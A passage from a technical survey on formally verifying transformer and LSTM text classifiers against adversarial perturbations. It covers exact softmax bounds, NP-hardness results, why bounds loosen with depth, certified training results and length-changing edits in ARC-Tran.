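At $s_1=4$ and $s_2=-4$ this claimed lower bound is 1.46, although no attention weight can exceed 1. The proof applies slopes measured along the edges at one corner to the whole box, which fails because the effect of raising one score depends on the others. Here, raising $s_1$ or lowering $s_2$ alone increases the weight from 0.5 to 0.98, so doing both cannot add 0.48 twice.

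Because an invalid plane can also produce a larger radius, the reported gains are not good evidence of tighter certificates without a check of the planes that the program actually used. Zhang and colleagues compared GaLileo with the combined method of Shi and colleagues on transformers with up to 12 layers, allowing one word's embedding to change. GaLileo's average radius was at most 9% larger on three-layer SST models. On six-layer Yelp models it was 1.45 to 2.91 times as large, with similar running times. (Zhang and colleagues claim gains of up to 3.24 times, but the highest ratio in their results table is 2.91.) A version of GaLileo that used zonotopes had 0.82 to 3.11 times the radius of DeepT, the verifier of Bonaert and colleagues.

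### The exact minimum over a score box

Bounding each weight first and adding up the values afterwards is unnecessary. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, a preprint from May 2026, solve for the weighted sum directly. Write $y_j = e^{s_j}$. Each $y_j$ lies between $e^{l_j}$ and $e^{u_j}$, and the output is a ratio of two sums:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j v_jy_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Hold every $y_j$ fixed except $y_i$. The ratio becomes $(v_iy_i+A)/(y_i+D)$, where $A$ and $D$ are the contributions of the other keys to the two sums. Its derivative is

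$$\frac{v_iD-A}{(y_i+D)^2},$$

whose sign does not depend on $y_i$. Moving $y_i$ to one end of its range therefore never raises the ratio. Doing this for one key after another leads to a corner of the box, so some corner gives the minimum.

A box for $K$ scores has $2^K$ corners, but most cannot be optimal. If $\rho$ is the minimum of the ratio, the sum $\sum_j (v_j-\rho)y_j$ is never negative, and it is zero at the minimum. The $y$ that minimises the ratio therefore also minimises this sum, and each key's term can be minimised separately. Keys with values below $\rho$ must have their highest scores, and keys with values above $\rho$ their lowest. A key whose value equals $\rho$ can have any score. Intuitively, raising a key's score moves the average towards that key's value, which lowers the average only if the value is below it.

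Computing the bound does not require knowing $\rho$ in advance. The program sorts the keys by value, then tries every $m$ from 0 to $K$, raising the scores of the first $m$ keys to their upper bounds and lowering the rest to their lower bounds. This gives $K+1$ candidates, so 16 tokens require checking 17 candidates instead of 65,536 corners. Running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate, so sorting takes most of the time.

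In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, the four candidates give 1, 0.320, 0.595 and 1. The minimum raises only the score of the key with value 0:

$$\frac{0 \cdot e + 1 \cdot e^{-1} + 2 \cdot e^{-1}}{e+e^{-1}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.320 .$$

This improves on the 0.190 from separate intervals and the 0.276 from the sum constraint, and some choice of scores in the box produces it. The maximum is 1.680 by symmetry.

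The values can also vary inside a verifier, so Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi replace each one with its lowest possible contribution to the margin. This is safe because attention weights are never negative. They solve each position separately and add the results. They take the score limits from CROWN, so they call the whole method Vertex-CROWN.

### Results on small image models

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi divided MNIST images into patches and treated each patch as a token. Some models classified only the digits 0 and 1, and others classified all ten. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

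| Task | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Two digits, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Two digits, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The large gains are on the two-digit task. With ten digits at radius 0.03, almost nothing can be certified either way. Gains were also modest when a residual connection and a small ReLU network followed the attention. On Fashion-MNIST clothing images, the certified accuracy of a model with 70.8% ordinary accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at radius 0.02. For these models, the program computed both bounds for each rival class and kept the better one. In a similar test on MNIST, this took 1.13 seconds per image instead of 0.11, nearly all of it spent computing limits for the scores, values and later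 layers.

Plain CROWN is also a weak baseline. On a two-digit model with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% at radius 0.03, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN. At radius 0.05, α-CROWN certified 6.7%, compared with 16.3% for Vertex-CROWN, which was also about 50 times faster. All the models had a single attention block, and none of the tests used text.

A test on synthetic attention heads measured how much looseness the softmax itself causes. With four keys, solving the softmax step exactly reduced the average gap between the certified margin and the best attack to 0.456, from 0.525 with the curved bounds of Wei and colleagues. With 128 keys, it reduced the gap from 0.677 to 0.543. Most of the gap therefore remained, though weak attacks may account for some of it.

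### What score intervals leave out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can get a better lower bound from the same values and score intervals. A bound that uses only this information must hold for every set of scores within the intervals, including the one that minimizes the weighted sum, so it cannot exceed that minimum. A tighter bound needs information lost when the scores were reduced to intervals.

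They discard information about how the scores move together. If a change to the text shifts all three scores in the example by the same amount, the weights do not change and the output is always 1. But the interval for each score can still be −1 to 1, and the exact solution over that box ranges from 0.320 to 1.680. Solving each position separately causes a similar loss across positions, because their worst cases may not all occur for the same input.

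Interval bounds also ignore the dependence between a key's score and its value. Suppose one key has score 0 and value 0, and another has score $t$ and value $t$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. The second key's value is lowest exactly when its weight is lowest, so the true minimum output is −0.269. Bounding the value and weight separately combines the lowest value, −1, with the highest weight, 0.731, and gives a lower bound of −0.731.

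Ataei uses a similar pair of keys to show that better use of the same ranges cannot improve the bound. If the score and value could vary independently, their ranges would be unchanged and −0.731 would be the true minimum. A method that receives only the ranges gets the same input in both cases, so its lower bound must be −0.731 or less. In a diagnostic test by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi on a very small attention model, replacing values by their lower limits loosened the final bound by 0.157, about three times the 0.048 gained by solving the softmax exactly. Conic relaxations are designed to recover this loss by keeping scores and values in the same optimisation problem.

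## What can be solved exactly and what is NP-hard

An exact certificate for a text model might be hard to compute because the input is discrete, because the softmax is nonlinear, or because attention multiplies a varying query by varying keys. For a single attention head, Ataei attributes the hardness to this multiplication, since the problem is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary within boxes.

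A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would also yield one for a large family of well-known problems in scheduling, logic and graph theory. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers assume that none exists (P ≠ NP). An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is also quick to check. Running the model once is enough to check a proposed adversarial input. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and many real ones may still be easy.

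### Hard cases without attention

Verifying a network can be hard even without attention or discrete inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

A logic puzzle shows why. Each variable $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and there are $M$ conditions such as "$x_1$ is 1, or $x_2$ is 0, or $x_3$ is 1". Deciding whether some choice of values meets every condition is a standard NP-hard problem. A ReLU network whose inputs range over $[0,1]$ can score any attempt. For the condition above it computes

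$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1-x_2) - x_3\big),$$

which, for inputs of 0 and 1, equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The network adds up these scores and subtracts $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ for each input, a penalty that is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The total can reach $M$ only if the puzzle has a solution. An exact verifier for networks with one hidden layer would therefore solve all such puzzles.

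Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting on every one could produce $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, cases. Their program avoided most of the splits because many ReLUs did not matter for the property being checked.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that choosing the best word substitutions under a limit on the number of changed positions is NP-hard, even for some classifiers whose score is a convex function of the input. The proof reduces subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, to this problem.

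A tiny classifier shows the connection. Suppose each word has one substitute, and replacing word $i$ adds a positive number $a_i$ to a total $t$. Let the score of the wrong class be

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-T) - \mathrm{ReLU}(T-t) = -|t-T| .$$

Its maximum is 0 if some of the $a_i$ add up to the target $T$, and negative otherwise. Discreteness causes the difficulty in this model. If each word could change partway, adding anything from 0 to $a_i$, the maximum would be 0 for every $T$ between 0 and the sum of the $a_i$, and no search would be needed. But subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so the example matters less for models with low-precision weights.

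For some classifiers, an attack that repeatedly makes the best single replacement is guaranteed to achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the largest possible increase in the score. The guarantee holds when the score is submodular, meaning that each replacement helps the attacker less than it would have helped earlier. Lei and colleagues proved submodularity, under further conditions, for a simplified convolutional network and for a recurrent network whose state is a single number. For these models, the attack also gives a certificate. If the attack raises the score by 0.6, no permitted set of changes can raise it by more than $0.6/0.63 \approx 0.95$.

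### Hard cases for whole transformers

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no program can decide, for every transformer, whether some text makes it produce a certain output, if the text may have any length. A verifier has to solve this problem when it looks for a text that breaks a rule.

The proof uses four-layer transformers that check whether a text describes a valid arrangement of tiles, given rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The first two layers work out the row and column of each tile, the third compares neighbours, and the fourth collects the results. Mathematicians already knew that no program can always decide whether a valid arrangement exists.

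The problem becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length $n$. It is then NP-complete if running time is measured against $n$ itself, and harder still if it is measured against the number of digits in $n$. Word substitutions keep the length fixed, so the NP-completeness result is the relevant one. A full transformer can therefore be hard to verify even though its words come from a finite vocabulary.

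Unlike ordinary transformers, the models in the proof use hardmax, which gives all the weight to the keys with the highest score, and pass each query-key product through a small ReLU network. Sälzer and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result also holds with softmax. The result also doesn't apply directly to incomplete verifiers, such as those of Shi and colleagues and Bonaert and colleagues, which may fail to prove properties that hold.

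### The exact worst case over a list of words

Within a single head, lists of words are easy to handle. Ataei looks for the largest output, with each value $v_j$ measured along one chosen direction:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

Suppose first that the query is fixed. Each key's score and value then depend only on that key's own word. Since the denominator is positive, the output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

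$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j - \lambda) > 0 .$$

This is a sum with one term per key, so a program can maximise each term separately. Let $H(\lambda)$ be the highest value the sum can take:

$$H(\lambda) = \sum_{\text{fixed } k} e^{s_k}(v_k-\lambda) + \sum_{\text{varying } u} \max_{(s,v)} e^{s}(v-\lambda),$$

where each maximum runs over the (score, value) pairs that the permitted words give key $u$. As $\lambda$ rises, $H$ falls steadily and crosses zero once. The crossing point is the exact worst case.

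Take one fixed key with score 0 and value 0, and two varying keys that can each have any of the pairs (0, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, 4). The best choice isn't obvious, because the highest value comes with the lowest score. The equation to solve is

$$-\lambda + 2\max\{\,2-\lambda,\;\; e(1-\lambda),\;\; e^{-1}(4-\lambda)\,\} = 0 .$$

A program can start from $\lambda = 0$, pick the pair with the largest term for each key, compute the resulting output, and use it as the next $\lambda$. Both keys have the same options here, so the program always picks the same pair for both.

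| $\lambda$ | Term for (0, 2) | Term for (1, 1) | Term for (−1, 4) | Best pair | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.718 | 1.472 | (1, 1) | 0.845 |
| 0.845 | 1.155 | 0.422 | 1.161 | (−1, 4) | 1.696 |
| 1.696 | 0.304 | −1.891 | 0.848 | (−1, 4) | 1.696 |

The output has stopped rising, so the worst case is $8/(e+2) \approx 1.696$. The program found it without comparing the nine combinations of pairs. This saves nothing with only two keys, but with twenty keys and nine words each, every round compares 180 terms instead of $9^{20}$ combinations. The search can also stop early, because any $\lambda$ with $H(\lambda) < 0$ is a valid upper bound. In the example, $H(1.7) \approx -0.008$, so the output stays below 1.7.

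The same example shows how much precision a verifier loses with other descriptions of the words. If it keeps only the score interval from −1 to 1 and the highest value, 4, the best possible bound is 3.379, about twice the true maximum. If it uses the convex hull of the word vectors, each key can also take any weighted average of its three pairs. The exact maximum is then 1.782, reached at a mixture of (−1, 4) and (1, 1) that matches no word. Allowing these averages therefore raises the maximum by about 5% here, far less than separating scores from values does. Ataei's method also solves the hull version exactly, although a maximum can then lie on an edge between two words.

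If the query's own word can change too, the program fixes each of its candidates in turn, solves the equation, and keeps the largest result. For ten words with nine options each, this takes 738 scores, compared with 3.5 billion sentences. A limit of $\delta$ changes also fits in, though Ataei doesn't treat this case. For each $\lambda$, the program works out how much the best substitute at each position would add to the sum, and applies only the $\delta$ largest gains. (If the query's word has changed, that uses up one of the changes.)

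Ataei ran a version for continuous changes on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, letting every key vary within a ball while the query stayed fixed. It took a median of 0.13 seconds per case. On synthetic heads, the time grew from 0.11 seconds for ten keys to 115 seconds for ten thousand. Exact answers can also be used to test attacks. On all 2,880 GPT-2 cases that Ataei compared, a gradient search from several starting points found the true worst case almost to the last decimal place.

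### Two tokens in boxes

Finding the largest output of an attention head becomes NP-hard when a query and a key can both vary within boxes. Ataei proves this with a head that has only two tokens, one of which is the query, and fixed values of 1 and 0. The second score is always 0, so the output is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the first score. Maximizing the output therefore means maximizing $s$.

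He builds that score from a graph. The maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The key $k$ has one coordinate per vertex, set to +1 or −1 according to the vertex's group. The matrix $Q$ has two rows per edge, and each computes the difference between the coordinates at the edge's two ends. This difference is 2 or −2 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 if it doesn't. The query $q$ has one coordinate per row, also +1 or −1, which can match the sign of that row's difference. Each edge between the groups then adds 4 to the product $q^{\top}Qk$. Allowing coordinates strictly between −1 and 1 cannot increase the maximum, because the product is linear in each coordinate separately.

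For a triangle, $Q$ has six rows, and the absolute values of its entries sum to 12. Ataei divides the product by this sum to get the score. When the vertices are divided into two groups, at most two edges run between the groups, so the largest score is 8/12 and the largest output is 0.661. If all three edges could run between the groups, the score would be 1 and the output 0.731. Proving that the output stays below 0.7 therefore means proving that no division makes all three edges run between the groups. This is obvious for a triangle, but no known method can prove the equivalent quickly for every large graph.

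Ataei proves that approximation can be hard too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the true maximum from above to within 1/200 of the output's range, even for two-token heads whose varying score moves over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. In the proof, he uses a semidefinite relaxation to compute, in polynomial time, an upper estimate of the product's maximum that is at most 1.785 times the true value. He then divides the product by this estimate. After that, a bound accurate to 1/200 of the output's range would give the size of the maximum cut to within 3.8%. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that approximating the maximum cut to within about 6% is already NP-hard.

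The 1/200 figure is small, and Ataei did not try to optimise it. His theorem does not rule out a fast method whose error never exceeds 1% of the range, which would be accurate enough for most purposes. The limit on the scores themselves is much stronger, but it depends on the unproven Unique Games Conjecture, as do many results of this kind. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the largest score of two tokens in boxes to within any factor below a constant between 1.676 and 1.783.

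The difficulty also depends on the shape of the region. If the two tokens vary in balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, a standard matrix computation finds the largest score in polynomial time. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is over balls when there are more keys or when the values vary. The product is therefore known to be hard over boxes, which IBP also uses, but not over every kind of region.

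### The dispute over the softmax

Ataei argues that softmax attention is not the reason transformers remain harder to verify than feedforward networks, and on computing time he is right. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi write that "softmax attention is the reason", but their own algorithm solves the softmax exactly over score intervals with little more than sorting. Ataei's hardness proof uses the softmax only to turn a higher score into a higher output, so finding the maximum would be just as hard with any other increasing function that is easy to compute.

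But Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi are mainly concerned with how loose existing verifiers are, and in those verifiers the softmax does prevent some inputs from being certified. Their exact softmax step let them certify many more images of two digits than plain CROWN. Liu and colleagues also found, in a small test, that a tighter softmax bound helped more than better planes for the products. A better algorithm can avoid these softmax losses, but over boxes, no efficient algorithm can remove all the error from the products unless P = NP.

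Ataei ran CROWN on the same heads of GPT-2 small with the query fixed and with it free to vary, which gives some idea of how much a varying query matters in a trained model. The table gives the median gap as a share of the output's actual range. The radius is relative to the length of each token's vector.

| Radius | CROWN's gap, query fixed | CROWN's gap, query varying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.0% | 18.6% |
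| 0.005 | 5.3% | 63.6% |
| 0.01 | 11.3% | 217% |

Some of this increase happens because the attention weights can move further when the query varies, which makes their intervals about 2.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The intervals have similar widths when the radius is 0.002 for the varying query and 0.005 for the fixed query. The gap is still 18.6% for the varying query and 5.3% for the fixed one, so the product seems to add considerable looseness of its own. This is a rough comparison of medians, and for the varying query Ataei could only measure the gap from the best attack he found. The tokens also varied continuously in balls, so the figures don't show how loose CROWN is for word substitutions.

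### From one head to a whole model

The method for lists works only in the first layer. Every later vector depends on all the words, so applying the method to a later layer would mean listing all the sentences first. Ataei claims results only for one head and names depth as the next problem.

Even in the first layer, different heads can have different worst-case words. Adding their separate maxima gives a sound bound on their combined effect, but there may be no sentence that reaches all of those maxima at once.

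Verifying a single layer exactly can be NP-hard for listed words. Neither Ataei nor Lei and colleagues state this, but it follows from the subset-sum example. A head whose queries are all zero gives every key the same weight, so it outputs the average of the values. If the value at position $i$ is 0 for the original word and $a_i$ for its substitute, this average is the total $t$ divided by the number of words. Two ReLUs after the head can then compute a score that peaks when $t = T$. An exact polynomial-time verifier for one head followed by two ReLUs would therefore solve subset sum. As before, the argument works only if the weights can have many digits. Ataei's positive result for discrete inputs therefore does not extend even to the small ReLU network that follows attention in every transformer layer.

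### Exact methods and the sizes they reach

Running the model on every permitted text gives an exact answer for any architecture, but is practical only when few words can change. For a 40-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, a program that classifies 1,000 versions per second needs 85 minutes if at most three words can change, and more than four days if four can.

Mixed-integer programming is an alternative if the model uses a different kind of attention. It optimises over ordinary numbers together with variables that can only take whole values, such as 0 or 1. Sparsemax replaces the softmax by

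$$a_j = \max(0,\, s_j - \tau),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 1 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1 and 0, where softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. Once it is known which weights are zero, the others are linear in the scores, so a 0-or-1 variable for each weight describes sparsemax exactly. Liao, Cheng and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to find exact worst cases for sparsemax attention.

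The products of queries with keys and of weights with values remain as quadratic constraints, which the solver must also search over. A 32-word sentence needs 1,024 of the 0-or-1 variables for each head, before counting any ReLUs. As Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out, the result doesn't apply to softmax, so it cannot certify an ordinary transformer.

Branch and bound can handle softmax itself. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, extends the method from ReLUs to general nonlinear operations. Halving the range of one factor in a product halves the largest error of the McCormick envelope but creates two pieces instead of one. Halving the range of every coordinate of a 64-dimensional query would produce $2^{64}$ pieces (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$), so a program has to choose the few splits that help most. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi write that exact methods of this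 kind can solve small instances but do not scale to softmax attention in which every token attends to every other.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the branch and bound of α,β-CROWN on very small attention blocks, with ten minutes for each image. It certified 50.0% of cases with four tokens of 16 numbers each and a radius of 0.05, while their own incomplete method certified 62.5%. With 32 numbers per token and a radius of 0.03, the figures were 29.2% and 50.0%. They counted timeouts, memory failures and internal errors as uncertified. A complete method with unlimited time and memory would certify at least as many cases as any incomplete one, so the search often failed to finish here. In their small-block experiments, branch and bound took between 268 and 395 seconds per case, and their method took less than a tenth of a second.

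## Why the bounds widen with depth, and how far training narrows them

Exact methods work only on very small attention blocks, so for larger models a verifier must compute bounds layer by layer. These bounds widen with depth, as Shi and colleagues showed when their certified radii shrank in deeper networks. The output range of one layer is the input range of the next, so errors grow. Bounding operations one at a time also widens the bounds, because it ignores how the operations offset each other.

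### How errors grow from layer to layer

Intervals can grow even when the true values don't. Suppose a layer replaces two numbers $x$ and $y$ by $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. Applying the layer twice gives back the original numbers, so inputs between −1 and 1 are still in that range after twelve layers. IBP widens each range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per layer, so its bounds after twelve layers are −64 and 64. If each layer instead mixes 64 numbers with weights of $\pm 1/8$, the factor is 8 per layer, or about 69 billion after twelve.

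Linear bounds handle this example exactly, because every layer in it is affine, but their errors at products grow with depth too. As a simple model, suppose the true half-width $r$ stays the same from layer to layer, but the relaxation of a product adds an error of $r^2$ each time:

$$r_{k+1} = r_k + r_k^2 .$$

With $r_0 = 0.05$, the half-width after twelve layers is 0.11, so the bounds are still useful. Doubling $r_0$ to 0.1 makes the final half-width 1.97, which is 17 times as wide. This may be why Liu and colleagues' better planes helped most in their six-layer models, where a small early error has more layers in which to grow.

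### A sum of maxima instead of one joint maximum

Ataei proves that bounding operations separately is costly even when every range is exact. Take a change $\delta$ with $d$ coordinates and a total length of at most $\rho$, and consider

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2 .$$

The true maximum is $\rho^2$. A verifier that handles each square separately needs a line above $\delta_i^2$ from $-\rho$ to $\rho$. The line is at least $\rho^2$ at both ends, so it is also at least $\rho^2$ in the middle. At $\delta = 0$, which is the middle of every range, the lines add up to at least $d\rho^2$, although the function itself is zero.

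Tilting the lines doesn't help, because it raises one end and lowers the other without lowering the middle. Mixing McCormick planes doesn't help either, because every mixture has the same error at the centre of the box.

A network's output also has a linear part, which a verifier can follow exactly. Ataei therefore subtracts it and studies the remainder,

$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) - DF(x)\,\delta,$$

where $DF(x)$ is the derivative of the computation $F$ at the original input. If every operation contributes a square with a non-negative weight, the remainder is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}\mathcal{Q}\delta$ for a symmetric matrix $\mathcal{Q}$ that collects the curvature of all the operations. Over a ball of radius $\rho$, its true maximum and the best bound $U$ from separate relaxations satisfy

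$$\max = \tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}(\mathcal{Q}), \qquad U \geq \tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathcal{Q} .$$

The trace adds up all the eigenvalues of $\mathcal{Q}$, while the true maximum depends only on the largest. The ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue, called the effective rank, is 1 if all the curvature lies in one direction and $d$ if it is spread evenly over $d$ directions. When some weights are negative, the verifier also loses cancellations. If one operation computes $\delta_1^2$ and another subtracts it, the result is always 0, but bounding the two operations with separate lines still allows a value of $\rho^2$.

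The variance in layer normalisation is a simple case. It is the sum of the coordinates' squared deviations from their mean, divided by the number of coordinates, $d$. If a vector can move a distance of up to $\rho$, the second-order part of the change in variance is at most $\rho^2/d$. Bounding each coordinate separately gives $(d-1)\rho^2/d$, which is $d-1$ times as large. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, the factor is 767.

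For a single layer of operations, Ataei's lower bound on $U$ holds for any choice of slopes. For composed networks, he shows only that its leading term doesn't depend on the slopes, and only if they approach the true derivatives as the radius shrinks. On single GPT-2 heads, running α-CROWN's slope search for 20 to 500 steps changed its median gap, relative to that of Ataei's certificate, by less than 0.1%. The threefold gains of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this because they measured the largest radius a program could certify in a deep model, where the ranges are no longer small.

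### The test on GPT-2 blocks

Ataei checked the prediction on a trained GPT-2 model. He let one token's vector vary within a small ball at the input of one block and followed the effect to the vectors that a head in the next block reads. He then measured the remainder along the direction to which that head's output responds. He used four pairs of neighbouring blocks, all twelve heads of the second block in each pair, and radii of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the vector's length. Without the first pair at the largest radius, there are 132 cases.

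The predicted looseness is the sum of the separate maxima divided by the joint maximum. It ranged from 33 to 722 over the 132 cases, with a median of 140. The effective rank accounted for a median factor of 11. Another factor of about 14 came from terms of opposite sign that no longer cancelled and from products whose two factors respond to different changes in the input.

Ataei stated his predictions before running CROWN on the same computation. In the 96 cases at the two smaller radii, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum. The predicted and measured looseness ranked these cases in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Over all 132 cases, the correlation was 0.90. Ranges that had already widened inside the block explain part of CROWN's extra looseness. When Ataei put CROWN's own ranges into the formula, the bound was only 1.11 to 1.54 times the result.

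A gradient search found true maxima within 1.5% of the joint second-order maximum at these radii, so the looseness comes from the bounds. But this looseness affects only the remainder. If the remainder is 0.1% of the output's linear movement, a 140-fold overstatement raises it to 14%. At ten times the radius, the remainder is about 1% of the movement, and the same factor raises it to 140%. A word substitution usually moves a vector by much more than 0.2% of its length, so the remainder matters far more for substitutions than in this test.

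When the softmax was counted as a single operation, the activation function in the small network after attention and the products of attention weights with values made up 79% to 92% of the predicted sum. Layer normalisation was not the main source of looseness here, despite the factor of 767, which compares two bounds on a term that is tiny at small radii. If a vector moves by 0.1% of its length after centring, separate bounds allow a second-order change of 0.08% of the variance. They allow 7.7% for a move of 1%, and almost twice the variance for a move of 5%.

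### Why some verified transformers leave out the division

Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ adds another loss, because the number on top and the divisor depend on the same vector.

Take a vector with two coordinates, 1 and −1, and let each move by up to 0.5. After subtracting the mean, the first coordinate lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and so does $\sigma$. Bounding the two separately allows a quotient anywhere from 1/3 to 3. But with two coordinates the centred value and $\sigma$ are always equal here, so the true quotient is always 1. If each coordinate can move by 1, the lower limit on $\sigma$ is 0 and the separate bounds put no upper limit on the quotient at all. (Real models add a small constant to the variance, which makes the limit enormous instead of infinite.)

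Without the division by the standard deviation, layer normalisation only subtracts the mean, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a bias. These steps are affine, so linear bounds pass through them without loss. Xu and colleagues followed Shi and colleagues in removing the division, because this makes a transformer easier to verify at comparable accuracy.

The models in both studies have one to three layers, so the results show that a shallow transformer can do without the division, but not whether a deep one could. The certificates also don't apply to BERT or GPT-2, which use the division.

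### Certified training of one-layer text classifiers

On images, certified training makes even loose interval bounds useful, because the network adapts to them. Xu and colleagues tested whether this also works for attention. They trained an LSTM and a transformer to classify SST-2 sentences, truncated to 32 tokens, as positive or negative. The transformer had one layer with four heads and 64-dimensional vectors. They took word substitutes from the lists of Jia and colleagues but allowed at most six words to change.

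Their training method uses IBP for the values inside the network and backward linear bounds for the last step. During the first ten epochs, each substitute $\hat{w}$ of a word $w$ enters with the vector

$$\epsilon\,\phi(\hat{w}) + (1-\epsilon)\,\phi(w),$$

with $\epsilon$ rising from 0 to 1, so the substitutes gradually move out from the original word. Over the same period the loss shifts from the linear bounds to plain IBP. Training then continues for 15 epochs with the substitutes at full distance.

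| Model | Training | Bounds used for the certificate | Unaltered text | Certified, one change | Certified, six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Normal | IBP | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | Normal | Linear | 84.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer | Normal | IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer | Normal | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| LSTM | Certified | IBP and linear | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
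| Transformer | Certified | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | Certified | IBP and linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Certified training worked very well for this one-layer transformer, doubling its certified accuracy for six changes while lowering accuracy on unaltered text by 3.5 points. Only about one sentence in a hundred was classified correctly but not certified. The image networks in the last VNN-COMP had a much larger gap between ordinary and certified accuracy, but the tasks differ a lot. Many words have no permitted substitute, and a 32-token sentence has far fewer versions than a film review. Xu and colleagues measured only certified accuracy, so their figures don't show how much of the gain came from real robustness and how much from tighter bounds.

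The certified accuracy of the trained models hardly changes between one and six substitutions because IBP, as they used it, does not account for the limit on substitutions and allows every word to change. Huang and colleagues built the limit into the input region by moving each substitute $\delta$ times as far from the original word. That can help a convolution, which mixes neighbouring words. The first step of a transformer treats each position separately, so the enlarged region gives it ranges $\delta$ times as wide as allowing every word to change. When Xu and colleagues used the linear bounds throughout training, with a limit of one change, the transformer's certified accuracy fell from 77.0% for one change to 73.9% for six.

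They also found a way to train with linear bounds when there are many classes. The usual method, like that of Wong and Kolter, puts a separate bound for each rival class into the loss, as if one input could make every rival do its best at once. Suppose there are two rivals, with margins $1+t$ and $1-t$ for some $t$ between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so the separate bounds give a loss of

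$$\log(1 + e^{0} + e^{0}) = \log 3 \approx 1.10 .$$

But when one margin is 0 the other is 2, and the true worst loss is $\log(1 + 1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.76$. Xu and colleagues instead treat the loss as the network's output and bound the sum of exponentials directly. If each exponential is bounded above by a straight line, the terms in $t$ cancel and the bound is exact in this example. Their method also needs only one backward pass instead of one per class. On image data with 10 and 200 classes, training this way took three to five times as long as normal training.

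### Edits that change the length of a text

ARC, a method from 2021, certifies LSTMs against a much wider range of edits. The user writes rules that match certain words and list what may replace them, and limits how often each rule applies. For example, one rule might delete "to" or "the", and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", each at most once. The permitted versions of "to the movie" then include "the movie", "to the film" and "to film".

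In an LSTM, each state depends only on the current word and the previous state. ARC therefore groups all edited beginnings of a text that have reached the same original word with the same number of edits of each kind, and keeps one interval per group. If a 32-word sentence allows up to two duplicated words and two substitutions, there are nine combinations of edit counts at each word, and so fewer than 300 groups. These groups cover about a quarter of a million versions of the sentence if each word has one substitute.

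*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extends ARC to a transformer in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in GPT models. The resulting method, ARC-Tran, has to handle two features that an LSTM lacks.

Deleting a word changes the position vectors of all later words, so ARC-Tran keeps embeddings and position vectors separate. If $t_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th original word and $p_i$ is the vector for position $i$, the word's input vector is $t_j + p_i$ when edits move it to position $i$. For example, if "to" is deleted from "to the", the input vector for "the" becomes $t_2 + p_1$.

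Attention also reads all earlier words at once. A program could store an interval for each earlier key, but the intervals would not enforce the limit on how many words may change. Suppose the text is "A B", each word has one lower-case substitute, and only one word may change. The permitted edits are "a B" and "A b". Each position's interval must include both the original letter and its substitute, so together the intervals also allow "a b", which changes two words.

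ARC-Tran avoids this by computing attention one key at a time. Write $s_i$ for the score of key $i$, $v_i$ for its value and $\Lambda(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Starting from $g_1 = s_1$ and $f_1 = v_1$, each step computes

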